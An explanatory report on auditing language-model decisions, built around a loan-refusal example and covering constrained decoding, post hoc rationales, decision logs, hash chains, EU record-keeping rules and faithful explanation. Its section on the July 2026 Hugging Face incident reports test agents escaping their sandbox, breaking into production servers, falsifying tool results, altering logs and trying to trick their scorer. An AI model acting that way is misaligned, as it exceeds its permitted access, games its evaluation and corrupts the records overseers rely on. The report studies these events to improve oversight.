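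Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but used the mask to block both words and permit only substitutes such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". The largest model's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%. It was still right most of the time because the substitutes included words with the same meaning. In the loan example, neither "approve" nor "decline" means "refer to a person", so the model cannot express that answer.

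### Masking one token at a time

A mask also has a less obvious effect when the schema permits a token but rules out most of the texts that would normally follow it. Suppose token A has probability 0.9, but only a tenth of its continuations, weighted by probability, lead to a valid output. Token B has probability 0.1, and all of its continuations are valid. The mask removes neither token, so the software chooses A 90% of the time. The mask then forces the text after A into a valid form.

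One could instead ask how often the model would choose A among the outputs that turn out valid without any mask. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact formula, which can be written as:

P(w | valid) = P(w) · h(w) / Σ P(w′) · h(w′)

h(w) is the probability that the model completes a valid output if it generates without constraints after token w. For A the product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and for B it is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. A's share is therefore 0.09 / 0.19, or about 47%, instead of 90%.

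The gap can be larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that gives every string of five binary digits the same probability. The grammar permits only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each of these 17 strings should have a probability of 1/17. Masking token by token produces 00000 half the time, because the first digit is 0 in half of all runs and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0.

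Grammar-aligned decoding methods try to sample from the model's own distribution over valid outputs. Doing this exactly is rarely practical because h depends on every possible continuation, as *GrammarRL* (2026) points out. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) approximates the distribution with a Markov chain. The software starts from one valid output and repeatedly proposes another, accepting it with a probability that depends on how likely each output is under the model. Every output along the way is valid, and the distribution moves closer to the correct one with more steps. Each step takes more computation, and the lender has to stop after some number of them, so some distortion remains.

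Matching the model's distribution more closely does not necessarily improve loan decisions. Suppose A is "decline" and B is "approve", and an approval needs no reason code. After "decline", the model would usually write a reason that is not on the lender's list, so only a tenth of those outputs are valid. Ordinary masking keeps the decline rate at 90% but distorts the reasons. Grammar-aligned decoding would reduce the decline rate to 47%, only because the list of reasons is too short. Extending the list would be a better remedy.

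### Field order

The loan model writes its decision before its rationale, so the wording of the rationale cannot have caused the model to choose "decline". The applicant's debt ratio may still have caused that choice, since the application was already in the context. If it did, the rationale is correct about the cause even though the model wrote it afterwards.

A developer can put the rationale before the decision, as *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) does with the "reasoning" and "answer" fields in its prompt for school maths problems. The rationale can then influence the decision, but it may not. Small-scale tests in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) suggest that such text often matters. Four small models got 26.8% of answers right when the schema allowed only an answer, and 40.7% when they could reason first and software packaged the answer afterwards. These averages cannot show whether the reasoning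 determined a particular answer. Testing that requires altering the reasoning text.

A model does not always generate fields in the order the schema lists them. *Multimodal Structured Generation* (2024) used serving software that relied on an old version of Outlines, a constrained-decoding library, which sorted field names alphabetically, so the fields had to be named "1_reasoning" and "2_answer" to keep the reasoning first. In the loan schema, alphabetical sorting would put "decision" ahead of "rationale", whatever order the lender had declared. Databases can also reorder fields when they store a parsed object, so an auditor should check the order in the raw text that the model produced.

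The argument from order does not apply to diffusion language models, which can fill in parts of a text out of sequence and so may settle an answer at the end before the reasoning above it. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) examines this with one prompt that requires the reasoning first and another that requires the answer first.

### Reasons the model has to give

When the reason code is compulsory, constrained decoding ensures that the model picks one, even if none applies. Suppose that after "decline" the model gives DEBT_RATIO a probability of 0.04 and SHORT_EMPLOYMENT 0.01. The other 0.95 belongs to words that the schema forbids, perhaps the start of a remark about the postcode. Rescaling turns the two permitted codes into 0.80 and 0.20, and the record will most likely contain DEBT_RATIO. (Some lenders instead compute reason codes from a scoring model, which is a different procedure with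 problems of its own.)

The lender can reduce this problem by adding a code for "none of these" or by allowing an empty value. *Prober.ai* requires every field in its schema but lets the model leave the quotation fields empty when it has no passage to cite. This helps only if the model uses the option. Verma tested a similar choice by giving models requests that none of the available tools suited. Qwen3-8B correctly refrained from calling a tool in 91.5% of cases, but Mistral-7B did so in only 46.0%. A lender that adds such an option should test it with applications that no listed reason fits.

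Software can also rewrite a rationale so that it fits the decision. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), groups of agents based on Llama-3.1-8B decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Each agent had to write an answer, then a reason in one short sentence. The software took the model's probabilities for the two labels, rescaled them to add up to 1 and drew an action at random, instead of using the written answer as the decision. The drawn action could therefore contradict the reason the model had written.

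This happened in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions in the setting where agents could see each other's rationales. The software discarded the contradictory sentences. In 11.0% of all decisions in that setting, it had the model write a new rationale for the drawn action, and in 16.2% it left the rationale empty. Magistrali and Shani call the new texts post hoc justifications. So in roughly 10,000 decisions, the stored reason matched the action because the model wrote the reason after the software had chosen the action.

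The 27.2% results from drawing the action separately from the text, so it does not estimate how often ordinary systems contradict themselves. Magistrali and Shani note that disagreement is especially likely when the two probabilities are close. But a lender could produce the same kind of record by adding a check that regenerates any rationale that contradicts the decision. The final record would look better, but the lender would have deleted a sign that something was wrong. Keeping the first rationale, with a note that the software replaced it, would preserve that evidence.

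### Valid outputs with wrong values

Singh and colleagues tested how often models fill the fields of a schema correctly. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with a checked reference. The texts included encyclopedia passages, meeting transcripts and scanned documents converted to text. Every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON in 99.3% of cases but got every value right in only 46.9% of its responses.

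One transcript gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35". The schema accepted the error because it only required text. A loan schema would likewise accept an income of 13,000 euros for an applicant who earns 31,000.

The strict scoring marked "United States" wrong where the reference had "American", and gave no credit for values in an invalid response. The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so longer reasoning might improve the results. Most of the tests described the schema in the prompt without enforcing it. When Singh and colleagues enforced it for three models on 115 transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

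Verma found much the same for tool calls. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid calls every time without an enforced schema, and enforcing one did not change how many were correct. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

### Whether enforcement lowers accuracy

Enforcement can also make answers worse. Ray tested three models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, comparing JSON requested in the prompt with an enforced schema that had room only for the answer. With enforcement, valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. A program that needs valid JSON would lose less, because many of the correct answers produced without enforcement were in an unusable format. Answers that were both correct and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

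A second test avoided this complication because the model's outputs were always valid, with or without enforcement. One of the models turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, and the share it got right fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were in the duration, such as a 30-minute request entered as 180 minutes. However, Ray's models were very small, and one of the three in the first test became more accurate under the schema. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, enforcement made no statistically clear difference to the accuracy of three larger models, including one with 120 billion parameters.

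The dispute over larger models goes back to 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reason less well inside formats such as JSON. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Format Tax* attributes most of the loss to the request for a format. Accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% with enforcement. Verma concludes that enforcement is the main cause, while Nguyen and colleagues found that it helps when the prompt and the schema call for the same format. Both tested models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

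| Study and model | Correct, JSON requested | Correct, JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Verma, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama3-8B | 42.1% | 71.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 90.9% |

For Qwen3-8B, the two studies report nearly the same accuracy with enforcement but different accuracy without it, and scoring probably explains much of that gap. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the software could not parse it, even when the only fault was a code marker around otherwise valid JSON. Without enforcement, 62.6% of Qwen3-8B's outputs could be parsed and 56.7% were correct, so about 91% of the parseable answers were right, the same as its accuracy with enforcement. The same calculation for Llama3-8B gives about 72% in both conditions. For both models, enforcement seems to have fixed the format without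 changing how well they did the maths.

Scoring does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B fell to 55.2% in Verma's test. Nguyen and colleagues used the older Llama 3 and different enforcement software, and either difference could matter. Ray found that one model's accuracy depended on which serving program enforced the schema. The schemas may also have differed in how much room they left for reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues put a "reason" field before the answer and described the same layout in the prompt. A schema that lacks such a field, or forces a layout the model would not normally use, could cause a drop in accuracy like the one Verma measured.

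Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking cannot reduce the probability of the right answer under certain conditions. With the reasoning text held fixed, that probability after masking is:

P′(right answer) = P(right answer) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

Each token of the answer has its own Z. No Z can exceed 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. The proof requires the schema to permit the right answer, which it would not do if that answer were "refer to a person". The proof also leaves out the mask's effect on the reasoning. When the reasoning is itself a JSON field, the mask can change its wording and so change the answer. Verma's result is therefore compatible with the proof.

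Ray favours letting the model reason in ordinary text and enforcing the schema only for the final answer, as do Nguyen and colleagues. With this method, Llama3-8B got 77.8% of the maths problems right, compared with 71.8% when it reasoned inside JSON. A lender can check whether the same holds for its own model by testing it both ways on past applications whose correct outcomes are known. It should count malformed outputs separately from wrong decisions, because its software can reject a malformed output, but a wrong decision in valid JSON will reach the applicant.

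## Decision logs: what they must hold and how they are protected

The loan model's typed output fills only three fields of the decision record, which show what the model returned. To answer its four questions, the lender also needs to record what the model received and what people and software did with the output. It has to choose these fields before anyone complains, because it cannot recover a credit report that its software never saved.

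### The fields of the loan record

| Field | In the loan case | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full context as sent | Instructions, application and any notes the software added | Repeatability and cause: nobody can run the same input again |
| Text of retrieved documents | The policy document the model read | Cause: an outdated cap looks like chance |
| Model version, as requested and as reported | The name in the lender's request and the name in the provider's reply | Repeatability: a re-run may use a different model |
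| Settings, seed and schema | Temperature, seed, permitted reason codes | Repeatability: nobody can reproduce the random draws or the mask |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | The request for a credit report, and the report | What happened: nobody can check which debts the model saw |
| Every attempt, including failures | The first call, which returned "approve" | What happened: a discarded decision disappears |
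| Raw output | The text before software parsed or rewrote it | What happened: a replaced rationale looks original |
| The lender's policy on that date | The 40% cap, or 45% after 24 months in the job | Compliance: the auditor may apply a later rule |
| Approvals | Who approved the refusal, and when | Compliance: a required sign-off may be missing |
| What the reviewer saw | The screen in front of the employee who signed | Compliance: the review may have been a formality |

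No single field answers the question of cause, but an investigator needs the full context to test for it by intervention.

The context can include text that neither the applicant nor the employee sees, such as notes an agent has saved from earlier conversations. Hagar (2026) measured the effect of such a note in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the same ten search results for each question. In some runs, the software also inserted a one-sentence memory that the user liked to read a particular publisher. With this memory, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

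No one could have explained the difference from a log of only the question, the search results and the answer. The lender would have the same problem if its agent had saved a note that applicants from one district often miss payments. If the agent were re-run on the application alone, it would not have the note and might approve the loan.

Hagar's software, TRACE, avoids this gap by logging the complete context and the exact request to the provider before every model call. It also stores the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. TRACE is a tool for experiments in which the researcher controls all the surrounding software, so it would not record a lender's live system.

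Retries are easy to record incorrectly because one call to a model can involve several attempts if the connection fails. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that observes an agent's network calls instead of relying on the agent software's own account. The recorder now gives all attempts at one call a shared identifier, but records from before this change can contain a doubled count of model calls. If a call takes two attempts, the loan log should include both and mark them as parts of one call, since an auditor could otherwise mistake them for two decisions.

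What an approval proves depends on what the reviewer saw. If the employee's screen showed the decision and the rationale but not the application, the employee had no chance to check the 42% or notice the postcode, and the signature shows only that they accepted a sentence about debt payments.

The identity recorded for an approval can also be wrong. Until version 0.107, one of NovaFabric's approval functions created a signing key for any new name, so one person could propose a change and approve it under a second name, and the record would show two people.

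### What a lender may be unable to record

A lender using a closed-weight model cannot record the activations or how many other requests were in the batch, and it may not get the reasoning trace either. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer documentation described interfaces that return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Both companies could also return the full trace in encrypted form, which a customer can send back with a later request but cannot read.

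If a long trace mentioned the postcode once, the summary might leave that out, and the lender could not tell. The record should therefore label the text as a summary. Also storing the encrypted trace costs little, and an auditor could use it if the provider agreed to decrypt it.

When a recorder fails, NovaFabric normally lets the agent continue and counts the lost entries in a separate file, so readers can tell that the record has gaps. That suits an agent whose work must not stop. A lender might instead hold back any decision about a person that its software could not record.

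If the loan log contains no approval, the refusal may have gone unapproved, or the software may not have recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may need to log the start and end of each phase. An auditor could then tell an approval phase that ended without a signature from one that never began.

### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues organise these requirements into five dimensions, and an audit needs all of them:

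- Action recoverability: the record contains the actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct them. A log that notes a credit check but omits the report covers the action without making it recoverable.
- Lifecycle coverage: it includes retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers between agents.
- Policy checkability: it contains the facts that each rule depends on.
- Responsibility attribution: it links each action to everyone in the chain behind it. For the refusal email, the chain might run from the email tool through the agent to the employee who started the case.
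- Evidence integrity: an auditor can tell whether anyone has altered the record.

Integrity supports the other four, since an auditor cannot rely on a detailed record that someone may have rewritten.

For policy checkability, Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition. Let F be the set of fields a rule needs, and R the set of fields that an auditor can recover from all the recorded steps that bear on the rule. The rule is decidable only if

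F ⊆ R

which means that every needed field is somewhere in the record. The earlier example of a loan record without the 14 months fails this condition. If the lender's software never stores the time in the job, the debt cap becomes undecidable for every applicant, because all the records have the same fields.

The definition is stricter than an auditor would need. At a debt ratio of 50%, the lender's policy requires a refusal however long the applicant has been in the job, and at 35% the cap does not prevent approval. The decision depends on the missing field only when the ratio is above 40% and no higher than 45%. The proposition therefore overstates the loss for this rule, although disputes are most likely in that range.

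It also gives only a necessary condition. Nian and colleagues restrict it to rules that software can check mechanically, such as a requirement for prior approval, which excludes the ban on using the postcode.

Three studies, all using tools the researchers built, support their wider argument that agent systems need better records and could have them. In the first, a scanner reported 617 security problems in six prominent open-source agent projects. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers infer that systems with such weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but they did not test whether anyone could audit the projects. The count may also include many false alarms. A later version of the scanner reported 680 problems in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automatically classed 615 of them as probably false.

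The second study timed Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. The list of measured steps does not include signing, but a signature of the type Aegis uses normally takes well under a millisecond. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so producing these records adds little to the total time. Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit with the records, so it is still unclear whether they are good enough.

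The third study tested what an investigator can recover when the logs are gone. The method slightly alters each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone with the keys can later tell which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, it attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was correct in only 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods.

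Those two ranges measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. But a method that fails in three cases out of four can give an investigator a lead at most. It also has to be in place before the text is written, which limits how well it can replace a log that somebody forgot to keep.

### Hash chains and signatures

A tamper-evident log usually relies on a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Take three entries from the loan log:

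1. The model returns "approve", and the connection drops.
2. A second call returns "decline".
3. The software emails the refusal.

With H as the hash function, the software stores:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Suppose an employee later changes "approve" in the first entry to "no response". The entry then no longer matches h₁. If the employee also replaces h₁, h₂ no longer matches, and so on down the chain.

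But anyone who can edit the whole log can also recompute all three hashes in a fraction of a second, producing a valid chain with a false first entry. The change can be detected only by comparing the new h₃ with the original, so the original must be stored where the employee cannot change it. The original h₃ is also needed to detect deletions at the end of the log, because the first two entries still form a valid chain without entry 3.

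The lender can sign h₃ with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. This protects the log from people without the private key, but the lender could still sign a rewritten chain. To guard against that, it has to promptly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor or a timestamp service. It could also print h₂ in the refusal email.

Nian and colleagues rank log integrity at four levels: no protection, append-only storage, a hash chain, and a signed record. A lender cannot reach the highest level retroactively. If it signs last year's log today, the signature shows that the log has not changed since it was signed, but someone may have altered it before then.

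NovaFabric can combine a signature with a timestamp from an outside service and an entry in an append-only log. All three depend on something outside the record. Anyone can create a key in the lender's name or set up a timestamp service that certifies any time they like. NovaFabric therefore treats an intact record as trusted only if it is backed by a certificate the auditor already has reason to accept. Checking the log takes about 1.2 to 2 seconds per million entries. These details come from the developer's account, which includes no new experiments.

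None of this shows whether the entries were complete or true when the software wrote them. If the software never recorded the first call, the chain begins with "decline" and passes every check. If it falsely recorded that an employee had reviewed the refusal, the chain preserves that claim.

### Record-keeping under EU law

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. It does not specify whether a loan system's log must include the retrieved documents, the seed or what the reviewer saw.

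Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, here the lender. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for many loan complaints, so a lender has reason to keep the logs longer. Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a lender does not have to keep logs that stay on its model provider's servers.

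These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail the Act leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging, was still a draft in 2025. Developers also have their own formats, and NovaFabric builds on several of them, including OpenTelemetry's conventions for describing calls to AI models. A shared format lets different programs read the same log, but it does not determine which facts a lender must keep.

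A thorough record can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need and lets people ask for its erasure. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data a company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. Once no exception applies, the lender may have to delete the applicant's data from the log, which is designed to reveal deletions.

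The lender can encrypt the personal data, compute the hash chain over the encrypted version, and destroy the key when the data must be erased. The chain still verifies, but nobody can read the entry. Hashing the data without encrypting it would be weaker, because someone could discover an income or a postcode by hashing every likely value until one matched. NovaFabric also relies on destroying a key to erase data, but it doesn't allow this while a legal hold is active.

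After erasure, an auditor can confirm that a decision took place but can no longer check it against the debt cap. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this tension but offer no tested way to resolve it. Storing less from the start would help, if the software supports it. NovaFabric's "minimal" setting is meant to store only metadata, but for now it keeps full prompts and responses, as the standard setting does. Its scanner for secrets also does not recognise personal data in general.

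### The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents in the tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a separate account by three outside researchers who had spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

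The researchers had about 1,300 agent transcripts with raw reasoning traces, and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's report, agents also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

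The investigators could check some of this by comparing records. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also match Hugging Face's account that the agents lost access on 13 July.

The timing of individual actions was less certain because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. The researchers reconstructed the times of the steps in between and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

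More seriously, agents had falsified the results of tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total. In one, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the output was "SPOOFTEST" and appeared at once. A hash chain would not have revealed this, because the entry was already false when the system stored it. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

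Agents also altered log files that they could reach. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary with the same title that the transcripts did not come from those files. The researchers saw no sign that any agent had edited the transcripts themselves. The message board was more exposed, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR considers it unlikely that they changed the board in any important way, but cannot rule it out. Signing the copy that day would not have shown whether they had already changed it, just as late signing would not help the lender.

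Some of the evidence had been available before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cyber test in which agents were using the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A second alert, on 5 July, led staff to an administrator-level compromise of an internal system. They took that system offline, but the managers responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages, and testing resumed on 7 July.

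The volume of data was a further obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had to hand much of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its account was misleading.

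Even so, the records are much better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Either aim would explain why they broke in and copied data.

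METR's conclusion is based on what the agents wrote in their reasoning traces and messages. Greenblatt reports that the reason they gave most often for joining was learning about the scorer, though some mentioned finding solutions to their own tasks or getting access to shared credentials. The agents may have had little cause to disguise their reasoning, since they expected the scorer to check their recorded actions but seemed unconcerned that it might also read their thoughts. METR does not know why this didn't concern them. Even an agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone can be wrong about what caused its behaviour.

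The agents' training might also explain why they joined, regardless of the reason they then wrote down. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and agents on the message board received requests and assignments from one another. Investigating this was outside the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

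The way the evidence reached readers adds some uncertainty. METR found that its AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, which may have made the agents' reasons sound better than they were. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts from the reasoning traces. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its editorial decisions.

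Researchers could have tested METR's explanation, for example by repeating the test in a secure copy of the environment, telling the agents at the start exactly how the scorer worked, and counting how many still tried to join an attack. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, and METR could not query it.

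## Justifications and causes: what makes an explanation faithful

The rationale in the loan record is "The applicant's debt payments are too high relative to income." Like the reasons the agents wrote down, it may not give the true cause of the decision. It might be a justification, a plausible explanation or a faithful explanation, and an auditor would check each differently.

A justification gives grounds on which the decision is acceptable, and the auditor checks it by comparing the facts with the lender's policy. The policy requires a decline here, so the refusal is justified regardless of how the model reached it. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, so the auditor could check it by asking them. A faithful explanation correctly reports what caused the decision. The auditor can't establish that from the policy or by asking people, because it depends on how the model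 responded to the application.

A justification can be useful even when it is not the cause of the decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a medical model that might copy a diagnosis from similar cases but explain it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can still use the explanation to check the diagnosis, but can't learn from it that the model relies on resemblance and so may misdiagnose a patient who only looks like the earlier ones.

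### Having a reason and acting for it

The philosopher Donald Davidson drew the distinction for people in a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe the switch will provide it. But a person can have a reason for an action and perform it without doing it for that reason. Davidson discusses a driver who approaches a turn, knows he ought to signal, and raises his arm. The driver had a reason to raise it, but he may have raised it to wave to someone.

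Someone can have a reason for an action without acting because of it, and Davidson took this "because" to be causal. His opponents held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a pattern of rules and intentions. He replied that placing the reason and the action in the same pattern doesn't show how one explains the other. A 2009 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described the causal view as dominant but still disputed. An auditor doesn't need to settle that dispute or decide whether a language model has beliefs. The loan application contains several possible grounds for refusal, and the model may have responded to only some of them.

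Causation alone is not quite enough either. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes an example from Davidson's later work. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go for that reason.

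Similarly, the loan model might misread the 42% as the interest rate on an existing loan and decline because the rate seems high. Lowering the figure to 38% might then produce an approval, as if the model had applied the debt cap. The auditor can tell which explanation is right by leaving the figure at 42% and changing the time in the job to 24 months. This raises the lender's cap to 45%, so the model will approve the loan if it was applying the cap, but will probably still decline if it misread the figure.

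### People who explain choices they did not make

People can sincerely explain a choice with reasons that did not cause it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

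In another of their experiments, which had a comparison group, 81 students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, students who had seen the relevant pair gave the expected answer, such as "Tide", 20% of the time, compared with 10% for those who had not. Nearly all of them remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. Even these reports were unreliable, because for some pairs far more students reported an influence than could have been influenced.

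Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often answer such questions from general ideas about what causes what, rather than by observing their own thinking. Their best evidence is a test with a passage from a novel. Cutting two descriptions from the passage made no detectable difference to its emotional impact, but readers of the full version believed the descriptions had increased it. Students who had read the shortened version predicted that the descriptions would have nearly the same effects, so the readers' reports may have drawn on the same general ideas. On this account, people will usually be right when the real cause is obvious. A model that cites the debt ratio whenever it refuses an applicant whose ratio is 42% might be right most of the time for the same reason.

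These results do not show how often people are wrong in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected errors. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects that the position of the stockings caused the decision process but was not part of it, so failing to report it does not discredit introspection. That may be a good defence of introspection, but it would not help the lender, whose rule forbids the postcode from influencing the decision at all.

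Participants in the stocking study explained choices they had made, but people sometimes also give reasons for choices they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants to pick the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes covertly showed them the rejected face as the one they had picked. Participants often failed to notice and gave reasons for choosing it. According to the British Psychological Society, these reasons were no less emotional, detailed or confident than the reasons for real choices. Interviews afterwards suggested that participants had missed the swap and were not just reluctant to mention it.

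Those reasons cannot have caused the choice, because the participant had chosen the other face. Magistrali and Shani's software created a similar record when it picked an action at random and then had the model write a rationale for it. A detailed, confident rationale is therefore weak evidence of what caused a decision. Barez and colleagues warn against assuming that models think like people, but the same experimental method can be used on models. The experimenter controls a cause, then checks whether the stated reason includes it. Researchers now do this with language models by planting hints in their prompts.

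### A definition by intervention

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to evaluate an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness separately. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) summarizes their definition of faithfulness as the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that human ratings of an explanation are not evidence of its faithfulness, because the raters can't see what the model computed.

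Nobody can read the "true reasoning process" directly, so an auditor needs a definition that leads to a test. Interventions provide one. For any factor in the application, let

effect = P(decline, original value) − P(decline, changed value)

with everything else held fixed. A stated factor is sound if changing it changes the decision, or its probability, as the explanation implies. An explanation is complete if no unstated factor has a material effect.

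Suppose the model declines the original application with probability 0.70. Changing the debt ratio to 35% lowers the probability to 0.20, an effect of 0.50. Changing only the postcode lowers it to 0.45, an effect of 0.25. The stated reason, DEBT_RATIO, is then sound but incomplete because it omits the postcode, unless the auditor considers a difference of 25 percentage points immaterial. The auditor should set the threshold for materiality before testing, because an inconvenient effect is tempting to dismiss afterwards.

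Researchers disagree about whether a faithful explanation must also be complete. Barez and colleagues say it must, whereas Zaman and Srivastava treat incompleteness as a separate fault. Testing completeness involves everything the explanation leaves out, so it is useful to be able to test soundness separately, using only the factors the explanation mentions.

The table applies both tests to the reason code DEBT_RATIO, with greedy decoding so that each version of the application has one outcome.

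| What decided the refusal | Debt ratio lowered to 35% | Only the postcode changed | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio alone | Approve | Decline | Yes | Yes |
| Postcode alone | Decline | Approve | No | No |
| Both contributing, and the model needed both to decline | Approve | Approve | Yes | No |
| Neither, because the 14 months in the job decided it | Decline | Decline | No | No |

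The lender's policy calls for a refusal in every row, so checking the justification would not distinguish them.

### Two sufficient causes, or one cause and a backup

A fact can matter to a decision even if changing it alone doesn't change the outcome. Suppose a model declines anyone above a debt cap and anyone from a certain postcode, and an applicant meets both conditions. Each fact is enough by itself to cause a refusal, which philosophers call overdetermination. If an auditor lowers the debt ratio, the model still declines because of the postcode, and if the auditor changes only the postcode, it still declines because of the debt ratio. An auditor who tests one fact at a time may therefore wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

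In 2005 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation, meaning the causation of one particular event, that handles such cases. Under a version that Halpern revised in 2015, a set of factors caused the decision if it meets three conditions:

1. The factors had the values in question, and the decision occurred.
2. Changing the factors would have changed the decision, while the investigator holds some other variables (or none) at the values they actually had.
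3. No smaller group of those factors meets the second condition.

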